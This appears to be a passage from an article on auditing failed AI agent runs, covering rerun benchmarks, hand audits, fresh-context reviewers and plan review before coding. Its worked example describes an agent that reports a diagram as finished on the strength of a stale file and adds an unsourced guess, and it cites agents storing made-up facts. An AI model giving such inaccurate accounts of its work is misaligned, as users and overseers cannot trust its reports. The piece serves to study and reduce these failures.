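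Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around such a test. The tasks take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, and the procedure is as follows:

1. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action for it.
2. The software restores the shop and the agent's context to the moment before that step.
3. It carries out the new action, and the original agent continues by itself. This happens five times.
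4. For comparison, the software repeats the process with the agent's original action.
5. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

The comparison in step 4 matters because an agent may succeed on a second try by chance. When the software restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. The experiments that replaced one earlier reply at a time had no such control.

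In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because its final email lacked required content. Nine of 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, up from one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times with the original refund. A judge that accepted any answer within one step would have counted both diagnoses as correct.

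The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, though Claude ran below its highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth, but it would have ranked first if Canale and Soulis had scored the models by how often they chose the same step as the others.

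For at least some models, finding a fault during a run takes a different skill from finding it afterwards. Five models watched runs and could replace one action just before it took effect. They stepped in on nearly all the runs that would have failed and on between 1 and 8 of 25 that would have succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it saw the finished run but by 30.6 when it acted live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards.

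A rerun gives only limited evidence of where a fault began. If it succeeds, the change was enough to prevent the failure, but an agent might work around a bad source at step 40 even though the fault entered at step 3. A failed rerun doesn't rule out the suspected step either. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting only one might not have prevented it. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) look for several linked errors in each run. They repair one and check whether the later ones disappear, but they keep all the tool results fixed, so a corrected search would still return the old answer.

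The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved states had left out the random-number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The test didn't use a model, and the final grades were the same, so it's unclear how much such mismatches distort real results.

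A developer can test for faults in the context itself without rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that edits the context at one decision and has the model make that decision again. The system sorts faults into four types: information that was missing, degraded, buried in other text or mixed with something false. In the README task, a developer could delete the line about the old server and see whether the next diagram still includes that server. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles randomness by resampling a step and comparing distributions of outcomes rather than single results.

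### Auditing one short run

Most users have neither saved states nor a benchmark's software, but they can check a short run by hand. Suppose a user tells the agent at the start to change only the README. The agent reads the README, draws the old server, reports that the diagram is finished and, after the user complains, adds the bike shed as a second client.

The first job is to list the statements the work depends on, with the source and date of each.

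| Statement | First source | Date of source | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client connects to a server | README.md | 14 months ago | The server's folder is gone |
| The diagram matches the project | The agent's own report | Today | Rests only on the README |
| The bike shed is a second client | None | Today | A guess, so ask the user |
| Change only README.md | The user | Today | Missing from the latest summary |

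The list shows that the repeated mentions of the server all come from one old file. It also exposes the guess about the bike shed, which has no source to list. In the 95-run study, requiring a source for each stored fact was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other check, mainly because it would have stopped agents from storing things they had made up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording who or what took each consequential step and the state it started from, since a fact can be correct for one version of the code and wrong for the next.

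The second job is to look for contradictions and missing conditions. Evidence that contradicts an error may be older than the error itself. In 32 of the 68 runs with evidence against the fault, that evidence was already there when the fault entered. Here, a directory listing from before the agent drew anything might show no server. To find missing conditions, the summary should be compared with the user's own messages, because compaction often drops conditions.

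Then the agent needs to check each fact that matters against the environment, by listing the current folders, reading the latest version of a file, or running a test after the last edit. Files are easy to check, but a claim about what a customer agreed to on the phone is harder, and the agent may have to ask.

After the false statement is corrected, the diagram and the agent's report also need correcting, because they depend on it. Agents in the 95-run study often skipped this step. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. The sample consists of failures, so, as with the ignored evidence, it is bound to contain few successful repairs.

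### A reviewer with a fresh context

The last part of the audit is to give the work to a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation. An experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help. They put a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. With the most effective of these three placements, the rate at which the model openly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and each of these increases was statistically significant.

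Part of the gain came simply from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, which directs the model's attention to it. The change made errors more visible but didn't make the answers more accurate, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

Fresh-context review has had modest results in direct tests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them in four ways. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

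| Review | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with the work only | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7 |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but its small lead over a single review in the old session could be due to chance. That lead would have been statistically significant if Song had not left out one set of same-session reviews. Song excluded the set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. All the remaining records for this experiment also lack the model's raw output.

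Using a different model may help more. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by Claude and one by another company's model together caught 56.7% of the same planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. Reviews by the small Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than Claude's reviews of its own work.

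A reviewer that sees only the finished diagram could miss both important faults in the README run. It needs the project's files to know that the server is gone, and the user's request to know that the agent was supposed to leave other files alone. Song's result for reviewers who received the request doesn't show whether the request helps with such faults, because the planted errors were in the work itself. It seems better to give the reviewer the user's exact words and access to the sources, and leave out the agent's account of why its work is correct. This setup is close to the independent judge that Claude expected to catch 74% of the faults in the 95-run study, but nobody has tested it against Song's simpler version.

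### Reviewing the plan before the code

Dex Horthy wants a person to step in much earlier. His team divides a large change into three stages, each of which can start with a fresh context:

1. **Research.** An agent studies the relevant code and writes down how it works and which files matter. A person reads this and throws it out if it's wrong.
2. **Plan.** An agent turns the research into specific edits, with a test for each stage. A person reviews the plan too.
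3. **Implementation.** An agent carries out the plan and updates it as it goes.

Part of the argument is that plans are quicker to read than code. Horthy says he can't read 2,000 lines of Go code a day but can read 200 lines of a good plan. Reviewing research and plans can also catch an error before other work depends on it. When he set out to fix a bug in BAML, a programming language with a 300,000-line codebase that he had never worked on, the first research document concluded that there was no bug. He discarded it and ran the research again with more guidance. He also had an agent write a plan without any research. By his account both plans would have worked, but the one based on research fixed the problem in a better place, and a maintainer approved it the next morning.

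Horthy says in his talk that the research should come from the current code, because written documentation goes out of date. Plans that include the proposed code are more reliable to carry out but slower to read. His team still reviews the finished code. He says a change as small as a button's colour doesn't need the process.

The evidence for this workflow is his team's experience. He reports that three people produced two to three times more output after eight difficult weeks of adjustment, with no comparison group. The timing of faults in the 95-run study gives early review some support. At most 37 of the 95 faults entered while an agent was setting up the task or making a plan, when someone reading the brief and the plan might have seen them. Another 34 entered while agents were carrying out steps, too late for a review of the plan to catch them.

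Such a review also depends on the reader. In the failed attempt to remove a dependency from a Java library, two people missed the false assumption in the research. Horthy attributes this to neither of them knowing the codebase well, and says that at least one person on such a job probably should.
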